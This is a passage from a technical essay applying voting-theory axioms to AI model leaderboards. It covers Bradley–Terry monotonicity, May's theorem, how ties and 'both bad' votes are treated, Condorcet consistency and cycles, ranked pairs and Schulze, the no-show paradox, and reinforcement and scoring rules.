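In the running example, 12 extra votes for a over b lower b's Bradley–Terry strength from 0.16 to 0, equal to a's. They also lower c's strength from −1.05 to −1.12, although none of the new votes involve c. This happens because c's strength is estimated partly from its record against b, and the same record implies a lower strength for c when b is weaker.

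The proof for three models follows the same reasoning. Fix a's strength at 0 and add votes for a over b.

1. Model b cannot rise. If it did, the old strengths would fit the new votes better than the new strengths do, and they already fitted the old votes at least as well.
2. For any given strength of b, some strength of c fits best. Call it $\psi(\beta_b)$. Votes between a and b don't involve c, so adding them leaves the function $\psi$ unchanged.
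3. The function $\psi$ is increasing, so when b falls, c falls too. Model a has thus gained on both.

Step 3 needs the win curve to be *log-concave*, meaning that each extra unit of strength adds less to the log of the win probability than the unit before. For the logistic curve, the slope of $\log\sigma(x)$ is $1-\sigma(x)$, which shrinks as $x$ grows. If b becomes weaker, c's wins over b become more probable and its losses less probable, so the best-fitting strength for c goes down. The cumulative normal curve, which the Thurstone–Mosteller model uses instead of the logistic curve, is also log-concave. The proof for any number of models is much longer, and Noothigattu and colleagues consider it their main result.

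Sequential Elo breaks monotonicity, though only slightly. Suppose models a, b and c start at 1500 with $K = 32$. Model c beats a once, and then a and b take turns winning 100 votes. Adding one win for a over b at the start makes a finish about 0.4 points lower. The early win raises a's rating, so c gains more from beating it, and the 100 votes between a and b then erase a's gain but not c's extra gain. Maximal lotteries, which return a probability mixture of models, can break the axiom by larger amounts.

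Monotonicity applies only to the two models compared in a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues generated random datasets on four models and varied the number of votes for b over c from 0 to 100. In one dataset, this reversed the order of a and d. Bradley–Terry also reverses their order on those counts, moving d from about 0.11 below a to about 0.20 above it, even though a leads their direct comparisons by 36 to 30. Judges had compared d with b 116 times but with c only 9 times, so d rises along with b. They had compared a with both b and c often, so the effects of b rising and c falling largely cancel for a. The maker of a could fairly object to losing a place because of votes on other companies' models, but monotonicity axioms of this kind allow it.

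### May's theorem

For two models, *positive responsiveness* requires that if a is winning or tied, and one judge then changes their vote in a's favour, a wins outright. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness.

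Suppose a rule satisfies all three axioms but, given 66 votes for a and 44 for b, picks b or declares a tie. Now suppose 22 judges switch from a to b, one at a time. By positive responsiveness, b now wins outright, with 66 votes to 44. But these are the original votes with the names exchanged, so by anonymity and neutrality a must win or tie. This is a contradiction, so the rule must pick a in the original vote. If the votes split evenly, anonymity and neutrality force a tie.

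Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and Bradley–Terry all agree with majority rule when there are two models. Elo does not, because it breaks anonymity. With $K = 32$, model $b$ finishes more than 400 points ahead if the 66 votes for $a$ all come before the 44 for $b$.

Positive responsiveness is the most disputed of the three conditions, according to *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates* (2023), which lists several replacements that theorists have proposed since 1983. The condition is demanding because one vote must break a tie even among a million votes. Arena's rank spreads violate it by design, since they treat two models as tied until the data separate them. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) shows that the weaker condition of monotonicity is enough when the number of judges is odd, no judge is indifferent and the rule must name a single winner.

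### Why three models are harder

With three models, the axioms no longer single out one rule. The usual explanation is that majorities can form a cycle, but the problem arises even without one. The counts in the running example could come from 110 judges who each rank all three models, with 56 ranking them a > b > c, 10 ranking them a > c > b, and 44 ranking them b > c > a. Borda picks b. *Minimax*, which picks the model whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, picks a, which has no defeats. Both rules are anonymous and neutral, and both satisfy a weak form of positive responsiveness, in which a judge who moves a winning or tied model from last place to first makes it the only winner.

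With two models, the margin between them is the only information, and a rule only has to respond to it in the right direction. With three, each model has two margins, and May's axioms don't specify how much a large win over one rival should offset a narrow loss to the other.

Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, add further axioms to May's to narrow the choice of rule. *Positive involvement* requires that adding a voter who ranks alternative *a* first never turns *a* from a winner into a loser. Many rules based on majorities violate this. *Immunity to spoilers* requires that if *a* would win without *c* and beats *c* head-to-head, then adding *c* can't make *a* lose unless *c* wins. With three alternatives, any rule that satisfies May's axioms, positive involvement, a slightly weaker version of immunity to spoilers and two technical conditions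 must choose among the Minimax winners.

Borda fails the spoiler condition in the running example. Although a beats both b and c head to head, adding c moves b into first place. Someone who thinks b's 100–10 result against c is real evidence of b's quality will accept this outcome and reject the axiom instead of Borda.

### Ties and "both bad" votes

May's theorem allows for indifferent judges. In the notation of Hansen's *Kenneth O. May* (2009), a vote for *a* counts as 1, indifference as 0 and a vote for *b* as −1, and the sign of the total decides the outcome under majority rule. With two models, the winner is therefore the same whether an indifferent vote counts as half a win for each model or is ignored.

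With three models, added ties can change which model comes first. Suppose another 110 judges compare b with c in the running example and all vote "tie". If ties don't count, b still wins 91% of its votes against c and has the highest Borda score, 0.65 to a's 0.60. If each tie counts as half a win, b's rate against c drops to 70%, its Borda score drops to 0.55, and a comes first. With 40 ties instead of 110, a and b would have equal scores.

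Some evaluators count a tie as half a win, and others leave ties out. Chiang and colleagues counted ties as half wins, as does *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which discards "both bad" votes. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings* leaves ties out of its win rates. Arena's leaderboards now mix two kinds of data, one of which is battles that Arena creates from one-model chats. Arena drops the votes of users who skip in these battles, so every remaining vote from that source is decisive, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

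Monotonicity doesn't determine which convention to use, because changing a vote from "b is better" to "tie", or from "tie" to "a is better", helps a under both. The choice depends on what judges mean by a tie.

Counting a tie as half a win is natural if a tie means that the two models are about equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested that interpretation on three arena datasets in which 30–40% of the votes were ties. They applied four rating systems to the votes in order, predicting each result before updating the ratings. When they skipped the updates for ties, prediction accuracy rose by a relative 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for an online version of Bradley–Terry, even though the systems still had to predict the ties. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

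Draws depended more on the prompt than on the gap between the two models' ratings. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and objectivity, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Between the models with the largest rating gaps, draws were only 4–11% less likely than usual.

Ameli and colleagues ran into the same problem from the modelling side. Two classic extensions of Bradley–Terry make ties more likely the closer two strengths are. Davidson's version, for instance, sets

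$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}, \qquad \pi_i = e^{\beta_i}$$

where a single number $\nu$ controls how common ties are overall. On Chatbot Arena data, these models' errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair cut the error by two orders of magnitude.

A tie is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally able, but this doesn't mean every leaderboard should drop ties. Dropping them improves accuracy only slightly, by at most about one percentage point for Bradley–Terry, and these gains come from ratings updated after each vote rather than fitted to all votes at once. Ties also matter to buyers. If 70% of users can't tell two models apart, the better one may not be worth a higher price, and a win rate that excludes ties hides this.

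Unlike other votes, a "both bad" vote compares the answers with a standard as well as with each other. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models a judge as rejecting both answers when even the better one falls below the judge's threshold for an acceptable answer. The judge may still prefer one of the answers, but the vote doesn't record that preference.

Voters' threshold for calling both answers bad changes over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The increase also appeared among votes by the same person and remained after controlling for prompt type. The share of decisive votes fell by the same amount, while the share of ties stayed the same. In 2024, when the data were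 densest, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

This is a good reason to leave out "both bad" votes rather than count them as half a win for each model. In the 14 pairs that Chen and colleagues could follow best, "both bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3% of votes. In a pair where the stronger model wins 70% of decisive votes and 18.7% of all votes are ties, the average in these data, counting half-wins would make that rise alone shrink the gap from about 94 Elo points to 82, although neither model had changed.

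"Both bad" votes carry information about whether any of the models is good enough, which no ranking can provide. Chen and colleagues suggest tracking the share of these votes against models that stay fixed. When they corrected each model's share for the monthly drift on other models' pairs, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

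## Agreement with majorities

With two models, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies May's axioms. With more models, a majority still prefers one model in every pair that doesn't tie, and several axioms require a rule to follow these majority preferences when they are consistent with one another.

### Three conditions

One model *beats* another if more judges prefer it than prefer the other. A *Condorcet winner* is a model that beats every other model, and a *Condorcet loser* is one that loses to every other model.

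- *Condorcet consistency* requires a rule to put the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one.
- The *Condorcet loser condition* forbids a rule to put a Condorcet loser first.
- *Pairwise majority consistency* applies when some order of the models has each one beating all those below it. The rule must then return that order.

In general, none of these axioms implies another. A rule that puts the Condorcet winner first and lists the rest alphabetically satisfies Condorcet consistency but not pairwise majority consistency. Conversely, suppose a beats b, c and d, while b beats c, c beats d and d beats b. No order agrees with all these majorities, so pairwise majority consistency imposes no constraint, but Condorcet consistency still requires a to come first. With only three models and no tied pairs, pairwise majority consistency does imply Condorcet consistency, because the majorities form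 a complete order whenever there is a Condorcet winner.

A Condorcet-consistent rule can even elect a Condorcet loser. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 70 votes to 30, and all three beat d by 51 to 49. Minimax picks d because d's worst defeat is the smallest.

In the running example, majorities prefer a to both b and c, and b to c. So a is the Condorcet winner, c is the Condorcet loser, and the majority order is a, b, c. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules return that order. Borda and Bradley–Terry put b first, so they violate both Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

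Borda and Bradley–Terry both satisfy the Condorcet loser condition. A Condorcet loser has a Borda score below 50%, and the scores of all models average 50%, so some other model must score higher. In Bradley–Terry, the fitted strengths correctly predict each model's total wins. If a Condorcet loser had the highest strength, the fit would predict that it wins at least half its votes against every opponent, so its predicted total would exceed its actual total. The same arguments in reverse show that neither method can rank a Condorcet winner last.

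### How b overtakes a

Keep a's results against b and c at 66 to 44, and change only how the 110 votes between b and c divide. The Bradley–Terry strengths are then:

| Votes for b and c | a | b | c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56–54 | 0 | −0.39 | −0.42 | a, b, c |
| 66–44 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.54 | a, b, c |
| 88–22 | 0 | 0 | −0.85 | a and b level, then c |
| 100–10 | 0 | 0.16 | −1.05 | b, a, c |

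Model a's 60% share against each rival fits a lead of about 0.41 over both, which would make b and c equally strong. But b's 91% share against c fits a lead of about 2.3, so no three strengths can match all of these results. The likelihood is highest when a sits between b and c, because a bad prediction for the lopsided pair lowers it more than a bad prediction for the close ones.

On balanced data the Bradley–Terry order is the Borda order, which gives a simple formula for the crossing point. Model b overtakes a when

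$$M_{bc} > 2M_{ab} + M_{ac}$$

In the example, the left side is 0.82 and the right side is 0.6. An example from Lanctot and colleagues falls on the boundary. Three agents, A, B and C, compete in five sports. C beats both A and B in most of them, but A beats B by enough that Elo gives A and C the same rating.

Changing the win curve doesn't solve the problem. In 2020, Noothigattu and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood violates pairwise majority consistency for every win curve that is strictly increasing, strictly log-concave and differentiable, which includes the normal curve of the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Their argument follows the table. By monotonicity, extra votes for b over c can only raise b and lower c, and with enough of them b passes a. (The theorem applies only to maximum likelihood. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which fits scores to a smoothed count of contradicted votes,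 falls outside it.)

### How often fitted scores contradict majorities

Noothigattu and colleagues also estimated how common these violations are. They considered three models with the majority order a, b, c, and drew each of the three majority shares uniformly between 50% and 100%. Bradley–Terry violated pairwise majority consistency in 16.6% of these datasets and Thurstone–Mosteller in 17.8%.

The Bradley–Terry figure follows from the formula above. If the three margins are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, b overtakes a with probability 1/12. By symmetry, c overtakes b with the same probability, so the total is 1/6, or 16.7%. Only half of these violations, those where b overtakes a, affect first place.

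The formula depends only on the relative sizes of the margins, so the rate wouldn't change just because real contests between leading models are much closer than this. If the margins were uniform between 0 and 0.2, the probability would still be 1/6. The assumption that the margins are independent is more doubtful. If a beats b, it will usually also do well against a model c that b beats easily, and b can't overtake a if a's margin over c is at least as large as b's. The true rate for three models with plenty of votes is therefore probably well below 16.6%.

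Daynauth and colleagues come closest to measuring how often rankings agree with majorities. They took triples of models in which i beats j and j beats k, and checked whether the final ranking kept the order i, j, k. Bradley–Terry kept it in 77.3% of triples in their Chatbot Arena data, and Elo in 68.2%. On SLAM, a dataset of 2,858 comparisons among 11 models, the figures were 56.7% and 52.5%.

These figures probably exaggerate the conflict. As described, the procedure doesn't require i to beat k, so some of the triples may be cycles, which no ranking can fully preserve. Many of the majorities may also be due to chance. SLAM has only about 52 comparisons per pair, so a model that judges prefer 55% of the time would fail to win a majority more than a quarter of the time. The comparison between methods is more informative because it uses the same triples for both, and Bradley–Terry preserved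 more of the majority orders than Elo on both datasets.

### Majority cycles

Majorities can form a cycle even when every judge is consistent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three people and three colours. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob ranks green, red, blue, and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red, so there is no Condorcet winner, and any ranking goes against at least one majority.

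On a leaderboard, majorities can form a cycle across prompts, for instance if one model is best at code, another at fiction and a third at translation. Cycles can also occur by chance. If judges are evenly split on all three pairs, the observed majorities will form a cycle a quarter of the time.

*Weak stochastic transitivity* is the assumption that no such cycles exist in the underlying win probabilities. It requires that if i beats j with probability at least ½ and j beats k with probability at least ½, then i beats k with probability at least ½. Any model with one score per competitor implies it. Researchers usually test the assumption by looking for significant violations, but *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) points out that finding none is not evidence that the assumption holds, since there may be too little data. This caveat applies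 to Daynauth and colleagues' report that the inconsistencies in their two datasets were statistically insignificant.

Toyoda reverses the test by assuming that transitivity fails and measuring how badly the votes fit the closest intransitive explanation. In the running example, that explanation is that judges are really split evenly between a and c. The test statistic is 4.43, just above the 5% threshold of 4.23, so these 330 votes narrowly support transitivity. The test needs the same number of comparisons for every pair, so it can't be used directly on Arena's data.

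The best evidence on human judges comes from *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. Statistical models that allow cycles predicted held-out votes almost no better than models that don't. *Inclusion Arena* (2025), which describes a rival platform that collects votes inside ordinary apps, reports some evidence of possible cycles on Chatbot Arena. It fits two numbers, $u$ and $v$, to each AI model, and when every $v$ equals 1 the fit reduces to a single score per model. The values of $v$ were close to 1 on its own platform but more spread out on Chatbot Arena. The test on held-out votes is more convincing, because a flexible model will usually find some extra pattern in noisy data. Any cycles in the majority preferences of Arena's judges therefore seem to be weak.

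Games between models give similar results. *Game Arena* (2026) had eight language models play 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of deception, and found no cycles in the full results. Cycles appeared in small subsets of the games but disappeared as the subsets grew.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if judges rank responses independently and at random, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as responses are added. With three such judges, any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18, so a set of 427 responses would almost certainly contain one. Cycles should be less likely in practice, because real judges agree far more than random ones and models differ in ability. A leaderboard with a cycle in the middle can still have a Condorcet winner at the top.

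AI judges seem more prone to cycles, at least on single prompts. Xu and colleagues found that an AI judge's verdicts on three answers sometimes formed a cycle, whether the models being compared were closely matched or very unequal. The models' overall win rates contained no cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that six prompt templates did little to reduce cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that an AI judge's choices may mix several orderings, each consistent on its own. If so, a single AI judge can produce a cycle as Ana, Bob and Carla do, and asking it the same question repeatedly won't remove the cycle.

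### Ranked pairs and Schulze

When majorities form a cycle, a rule has to overrule at least one of them. *Ranked pairs*, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, and *Schulze's method* both use the size of each victory to decide which. Suppose 46 judges rank four models, with these results:

| Result | Votes | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| c beats d | 30–16 | 14 |
| a beats b | 29–17 | 12 |
| b beats c | 27–19 | 8 |
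| d beats a | 26–20 | 6 |
| c beats a | 25–21 | 4 |
| d beats b | 24–22 | 2 |

Every model loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner. Ranked pairs goes through the pairwise results from the largest lead to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with results already accepted.

1. It accepts c over d, a over b and b over c, which together give the order a, b, c, d.
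2. It reaches d over a, which would complete a cycle, and skips it.
3. It skips c over a and d over b for the same reason.

The final ranking is a, b, c, d.

Schulze's method compares chains of victories. A chain's strength is the smallest lead in it, and one model ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. The strongest chain from a to d is a over b, b over c, c over d, with strength 8. The strongest chain from d to a is the direct victory, with strength 6, so a ranks above d despite losing to it. Model a also ranks above b, with strengths of 12 and 6, and above c, with strengths of 8 and 6, so it comes first. The other comparisons again give the ranking a, b, c, d.

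*The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) describes how to defend such a winner, a, against the objection that a majority prefers d to a. The defence is a chain of majority victories leading from a to d, each at least as large as d's victory over a. Every winner under either method has this defence. Both methods also satisfy Condorcet consistency and the Condorcet loser condition, and they return the majority order if there is one, because there are then no cycles to break.

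With three models, ranked pairs and Schulze's method both drop the smallest victory in a cycle. With four or more, they can disagree, because ranked pairs ignores any result it has skipped, while Schulze's method can still use that result as a link in a chain.

### Majorities or margins

The case for majority rule is clearest when most judges have the same favourite. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red, green, blue. Red wins 7 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, so Borda picks red, although three of the five think blue is best. Similarly, if 110 judges with complete rankings cast the votes in the running example, as in the previous section, 66 of them rank a first. A company choosing between a and b for these people would please more of them with a, and how often b beats c seems irrelevant.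 *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) adds that the majority verdict on two models depends only on comparisons between those two, so entering or removing other models can't change it.

However, majority rule discards information, because it treats 56–54 and 100–10 as the same result. Model a loses to c, the weakest model, 40% of the time, while b loses to c only 9% of the time, which suggests that a's answers are poor more often than b's. Noothigattu and colleagues don't consider their counterexample pathological, since the fit goes against a modest majority for a over b in order to match the very strong majority for b over c.

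Defenders of majority rule can reply that weak preferences can produce a large margin, since a hundred judges may each find b only slightly better than c. This is especially likely when the two models are similar, because judges then compare them on the few details that differ. Bakshi and colleagues found this effect on Arena. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied only 60.3%. For two versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what Bradley–Terry predicts from their scores. If b and c were two such versions, b's 91% would correspond to about 84% between unrelated models. That is still above the 80% at which b overtakes a, so b would still come first here, but similarity could change the winner in a closer case.

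Margins are also useful only if the judge's confidence is informative. *Who can we trust?* (2026) compared two ways of ranking summaries from AI judges' verdicts, one using the judges' probabilities and one counting only which summary each judge preferred. For one small judge, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, ignoring the probabilities raised the average correlation with human judgments from 0.33 to 0.36. The judges with the most cycles generally gained most from this. The probabilities are one judge's confidence, not shares of many people's votes, so the finding is weak evidence about human leaderboards, but it suggests caution about margins from AI judges.

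I think sampling noise is the best reason to count margins on a large leaderboard. Suppose the best model wins 52% of the time against each of ten close rivals, and each pair has 100 votes. It has about a 62% chance of winning a majority against any one of them, and less than a 1% chance of beating all ten. Its average win rate over the same 1,000 votes would have a standard error of only 1.6 percentage points. A leaderboard that followed observed majorities would often find no Condorcet winner, even when one existed. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) gives two related reasons to prefer Borda: a Borda winner always exists, and it is less sensitive to estimation errors.

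The dispute disappears if the win probabilities satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. This requires that if i beats j and j beats k, each with probability at least ½, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } k) \ge \max\{P(i \text{ beats } j),\ P(j \text{ beats } k)\}$$

Akash and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the Condorcet winner also has the top Borda score. Let a be the Condorcet winner, b any other model and x a third. If b beats x, the condition implies that a beats x at least as often as b does. If b loses to x, a does better than b against x because a beats every other model. So a does at least as well as b against every third model, and a also beats b directly.

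The Bradley–Terry model implies strong stochastic transitivity. If the model were true and votes were plentiful, its scores would agree with every majority. The running example violates strong stochastic transitivity, since a should beat c at least 91% of the time but does so only 60% of the time. The Arena results for Llama 3 suggest smaller violations in real data. A model slightly better than Llama 3 70B but from another family would probably beat Llama 3 8B about 61% of the time, less often than Llama 3 70B does.

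Small violations can matter between closely matched models. If a beats b with 51% of the votes and the two do equally well against every other model except one, b needs to do only two percentage points better than a against that model to tie on Borda score. But a 51% majority is a weak reason to rank a above b.

Some rules use margins without giving up Condorcet consistency. In *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, Goto and Nakada (2026) study rules that repeatedly calculate Borda scores and eliminate the lowest-scoring alternatives. Baldwin's rule removes only the lowest scorer in each round, while Nanson's removes every alternative at or below the average. A Condorcet winner always scores above average, so it survives every round. In the running example, both rules rank a first. Baldwin's rule removes c, and a then beats b by 66 to 44. Nanson's rule also removes only c in the first round, since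 a and b both score above 50%.

These rules have been used in practice, notably at the University of Melbourne and in the city of Marquette, Michigan, which eventually repealed its rule because counting was too complex. Counting is easier for a computer, but the final rounds still rely on the few votes between the leading models. Condorcet-consistent rules that pick a single model also violate reinforcement.

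### When voting backfires

Another drawback of Condorcet consistency is that a judge can get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. In *Condorcet's Principle Implies the No Show Paradox* (1988), the economist Hervé Moulin proved that this can happen under every Condorcet-consistent rule that picks a single winner, given four or more candidates and enough voters.

This happens in the four-model example when two more judges both rank the models d, a, c, b. Their ballots raise d's lead over a from 6 to 8 and reduce b's lead over c from 8 to 6. Ranked pairs now accepts d over a before it considers b over c, which it must then skip. The new ranking is c, d, a, b. Schulze's method also moves c into first place. Both new judges prefer the previous winner, a, to c, so they would have got a winner they liked better by not voting.

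Borda avoids this problem when judges rank every model, because each ballot gives more points to the models the judge ranks higher. The two new ballots would raise a's score relative to c's.

But most people who judge AI models compare only two at a time, and an honest vote can then lead to a result the judge likes less under Borda and Bradley–Terry as well. In the running example, a and b tie when b leads c by 88 to 22. Suppose the next judge ranks a first, b second and c third, and the site shows them b and c. An honest vote for b breaks the tie and puts b ahead of a, the judge's favourite. Monotonicity allows this because it guarantees only that the vote won't hurt b or help c.

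Ranked pairs and Schulze's method keep model a in first place here, but they can have the same problem when majorities form a cycle. A vote for b over c may enlarge that victory so that it is no longer the smallest in the cycle. The method then drops a different victory, which can put the judge's least favorite model first.

None of this gives an Arena visitor much reason to abstain or lie. The visitor doesn't know which models wrote the answers or how close the relevant contests are, and one vote among millions will almost never change the order. The risk is greater on a small panel that ranks a handful of models, where two ballots can decide the winner. The organiser can at least hide the running totals until everyone has voted, so no judge can tell whether voting would backfire.

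## Agreement when datasets are combined

Evaluators often split their votes by type of prompt or by date. A site may publish separate leaderboards for coding and creative writing, or for each month, beside an overall leaderboard. If model a is ahead of b on coding prompts and also on all the others, most readers will expect a to be ahead overall. Lanctot and colleagues, who treat tasks as voters, want an evaluation method to keep any result on which separate subsets of tasks agree when those subsets are combined. If combining them can reverse the result, an organiser can favour a model by choosing whether to publish the parts or the whole.

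### Three versions of the axiom

For winner sets, the axiom is *reinforcement*. Let $F(D)$ be the set of winners on dataset $D$, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ come from separate groups of judges. Then

$$F(D_1) \cap F(D_2) \neq \varnothing \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(D_1 + D_2) = F(D_1) \cap F(D_2)$$

If one group's winners are a and b and the other's are b and c, then b must be the only winner when the groups merge. If the groups have no winner in common, the axiom does not restrict the merged result.

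Some rules return a set of rankings because several can tie for best. Reinforcement for rankings uses the same formula, with $F(D)$ as that set. Young and Levenglick (1977) point out in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* that neither version implies the other. If two groups agree that a is best but order b and c differently, reinforcement for winners requires a to win the merged vote, while reinforcement for rankings requires nothing. Conversely, suppose a rule puts the Borda winner first and lists the rest in alphabetical order when the number of judges is even, and in reverse alphabetical order when it is odd. Its winners satisfy reinforcement, but its rankings do not, because two odd-sized groups with the same ranking can merge into an even-sized group with a different one.

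*Separability* requires that if a ranks above b in both datasets, a also ranks above b in their union, wherever the other models rank. Noothigattu and colleagues use this version. The classical theorems require a stronger one, which *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin, 2003) sets out. It adds that a must rank above b in the union if a ranks above b in one dataset and ties with b in the other, and that two models that tie in both datasets must tie in the union. For rules that return one ranking, possibly with ties, this stronger version implies both forms of reinforcement. For example, a model at the top in both datasets can't rank below any other model in the union, and it must rank strictly above every model that was not at the top in both.

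Full separability's requirement about ties fits badly with statistical practice. A leaderboard that treats two models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap may show a tie in each of ten categories but a clear lead overall, because ten times as many votes give narrower intervals. The leaderboard should violate full separability in this case, since the ties only reflect a shortage of data. The axiom makes more sense for the scores themselves than for ties of this kind.

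Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, adapt the idea to learned reward models, which predict how much people will like a response. If every sufficiently large subset of voters would lead the model to score one response above another by more than some margin, the whole population must do so too. Every rule satisfies this condition as written, because the whole population is one of its own subsets. Limiting the condition to smaller subsets would make it a real constraint, but it would still be much weaker than separability, which applies as soon as two groups agree.

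### From separability to scoring rules

The full version of separability turns out to be very restrictive. John Smith proved the main result in 1973, and Peyton Young gave a shorter proof in 1974. It rests on these assumptions:

- Every judge ranks all the models, without ties.
- The list of models stays the same, but the rule gives a result for any finite number of judges and any combination of their rankings.
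- The result is a ranking, which may contain ties.
- The rule is anonymous and neutral.
- The rule satisfies full separability.

Only *scoring rules* meet all of these. A scoring rule gives a model a fixed number of points for each first place, another number for each second place and so on, and ranks the models by their totals. Further sets of points, applied in turn, may break any remaining ties. In 1975 Young proved the corresponding theorem for winner sets, with reinforcement in place of separability.

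A further axiom, *continuity*, removes the tie-breaking stages. Suppose a rule counts first places and breaks ties by second places. If half the judges rank the models a, b, c and half rank them b, c, a, then a and b tie on first places and b wins on second places. But if one judge in the second half drops out, a moves ahead, however large the two halves are. Continuity forbids this. If a stays ahead as its lead in the share of first places shrinks towards zero, then b can at most tie with a when that lead is gone.

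The proof is geometric. By anonymity, only the share of judges with each ranking matters, so a dataset is a point in space with one coordinate per possible ranking. By separability, mixing two datasets that put a above b gives another that puts a above b, so these datasets form a convex region, one without dents or holes. By neutrality, the datasets that put b above a form the mirror image of this region. Two convex regions that cover everything except ties must meet along a flat boundary. A flat boundary corresponds to a linear equation in the vote counts, so each ballot raises or lowers a's lead over b by a fixed amount, which is the difference between their points on that ballot.

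The assumptions so far do not require a higher place to earn more points. A rule that gives two points for last place and none for first satisfies all of them, as does a rule that gives no points and leaves all candidates tied. Excluding the first rule requires monotonicity or Pareto efficiency.

Another theorem from Young's 1974 work narrows the family to Borda. It concerns winner sets and assumes neutrality, reinforcement and two conditions that are easy to accept. *Faithfulness* requires that when there is only one judge, their favourite wins. *Cancellation* requires that all models win if every pair is exactly tied. Borda is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions, and Young did not need to assume anonymity.

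An example with three models shows why cancellation leads to the Borda count. Suppose first place earns 1 point, second place $s$ and third place 0, and one judge ranks the models a, b, c while another ranks them c, b, a. Every pair is tied one vote to one, so cancellation requires the models' totals to be equal. The totals are 1 for a, $2s$ for b and 1 for c, so $s = \tfrac12$, which is Borda. Counting only first places would set $s = 0$ and rank b below a and c.

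Cancellation is easy to justify for leaderboards. A rule that uses only comparison counts gives the same result for these two judges as for any other complete tie, and neutrality requires it to treat all three models alike. So if judges rank every model, Borda is the only neutral and faithful rule that uses only comparison counts and satisfies reinforcement.

Arena's judges vote on single pairs, but Myerson's *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption* extends the result to ballots that need not be rankings. Reinforcement, neutrality and an axiom called *overwhelming majorities* still lead to a scoring rule. Under overwhelming majorities, a large enough group always outweighs a small one, except that the small group can break the large group's ties.

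Applied to pairwise votes, this has an awkward consequence. By neutrality, each vote must give some number of points $x$ to the winner, $y$ to the loser and $z$ to every model that took no part. If $W_i$ and $L_i$ are a model's total wins and losses, the winners are then the models with the highest value of

$$(x - z)\,W_i + (y - z)\,L_i$$

If opposite votes on a pair cancel out, a model's score is its wins minus its losses, up to a constant factor. The strength of its opponents has no effect. A model that wins 900 of 1,000 comparisons with a weak opponent gets 800 points, while one that wins 60 of 100 against the strongest opponent gets 20.

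Csató (2017), in *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods*, reaches a similar conclusion about rankings. Csató proves that if a rule is neutral, fully separable and treats all models as equal when every comparison is a draw, then the order of two models can't depend on any vote between two others. This is acceptable when all models have met equally often, but if one model has faced strong opponents and another weak ones, correcting for that difference requires the votes between those opponents. Csató concludes that full separability is undesirable on unbalanced data.

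### The clash with Condorcet consistency

Reinforcement for winners conflicts with Condorcet consistency even on balanced data, as an example with nine judges shows. In group 1, two judges rank the models a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, a, b. In group 2, two judges rank them a, c, b and one ranks them c, a, b.

| | a against b | b against c | c against a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4–2 | 4–2 | 4–2 |
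| Group 2 | 3–0 | 0–3 | 1–2 |
| Merged | 7–2 | 4–5 | 5–4 |

Group 1 is a symmetric cycle like the one described earlier, so an anonymous and neutral rule must declare a three-way tie. In group 2, a beats both rivals and is the Condorcet winner. The groups share only a as a winner, so reinforcement requires a to win alone when they merge. But in the merged group, c beats both a and b by 5 to 4, so Condorcet consistency requires c to win. No anonymous and neutral rule that returns winners can satisfy both reinforcement and Condorcet consistency. Borda picks a, which has 11 pairwise wins to c's 10.

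The perfect symmetry of group 1 makes the example short, but Young and Levenglick's proof can start from any dataset in which every model loses to some other model. Suppose $n$ judges cast the ballots, the rule picks a, and b beats a by $m$ votes.

1. Add a copy of every judge. By reinforcement, a is still a winner among the $2n$ judges, and b now beats a by $2m$.
2. Bring in a second group, in which $n + m$ judges rank a first and b second and $n$ judges rank b first and a second. They all rank the other models lower. Model a is the Condorcet winner of this group, by $m$ votes over b.
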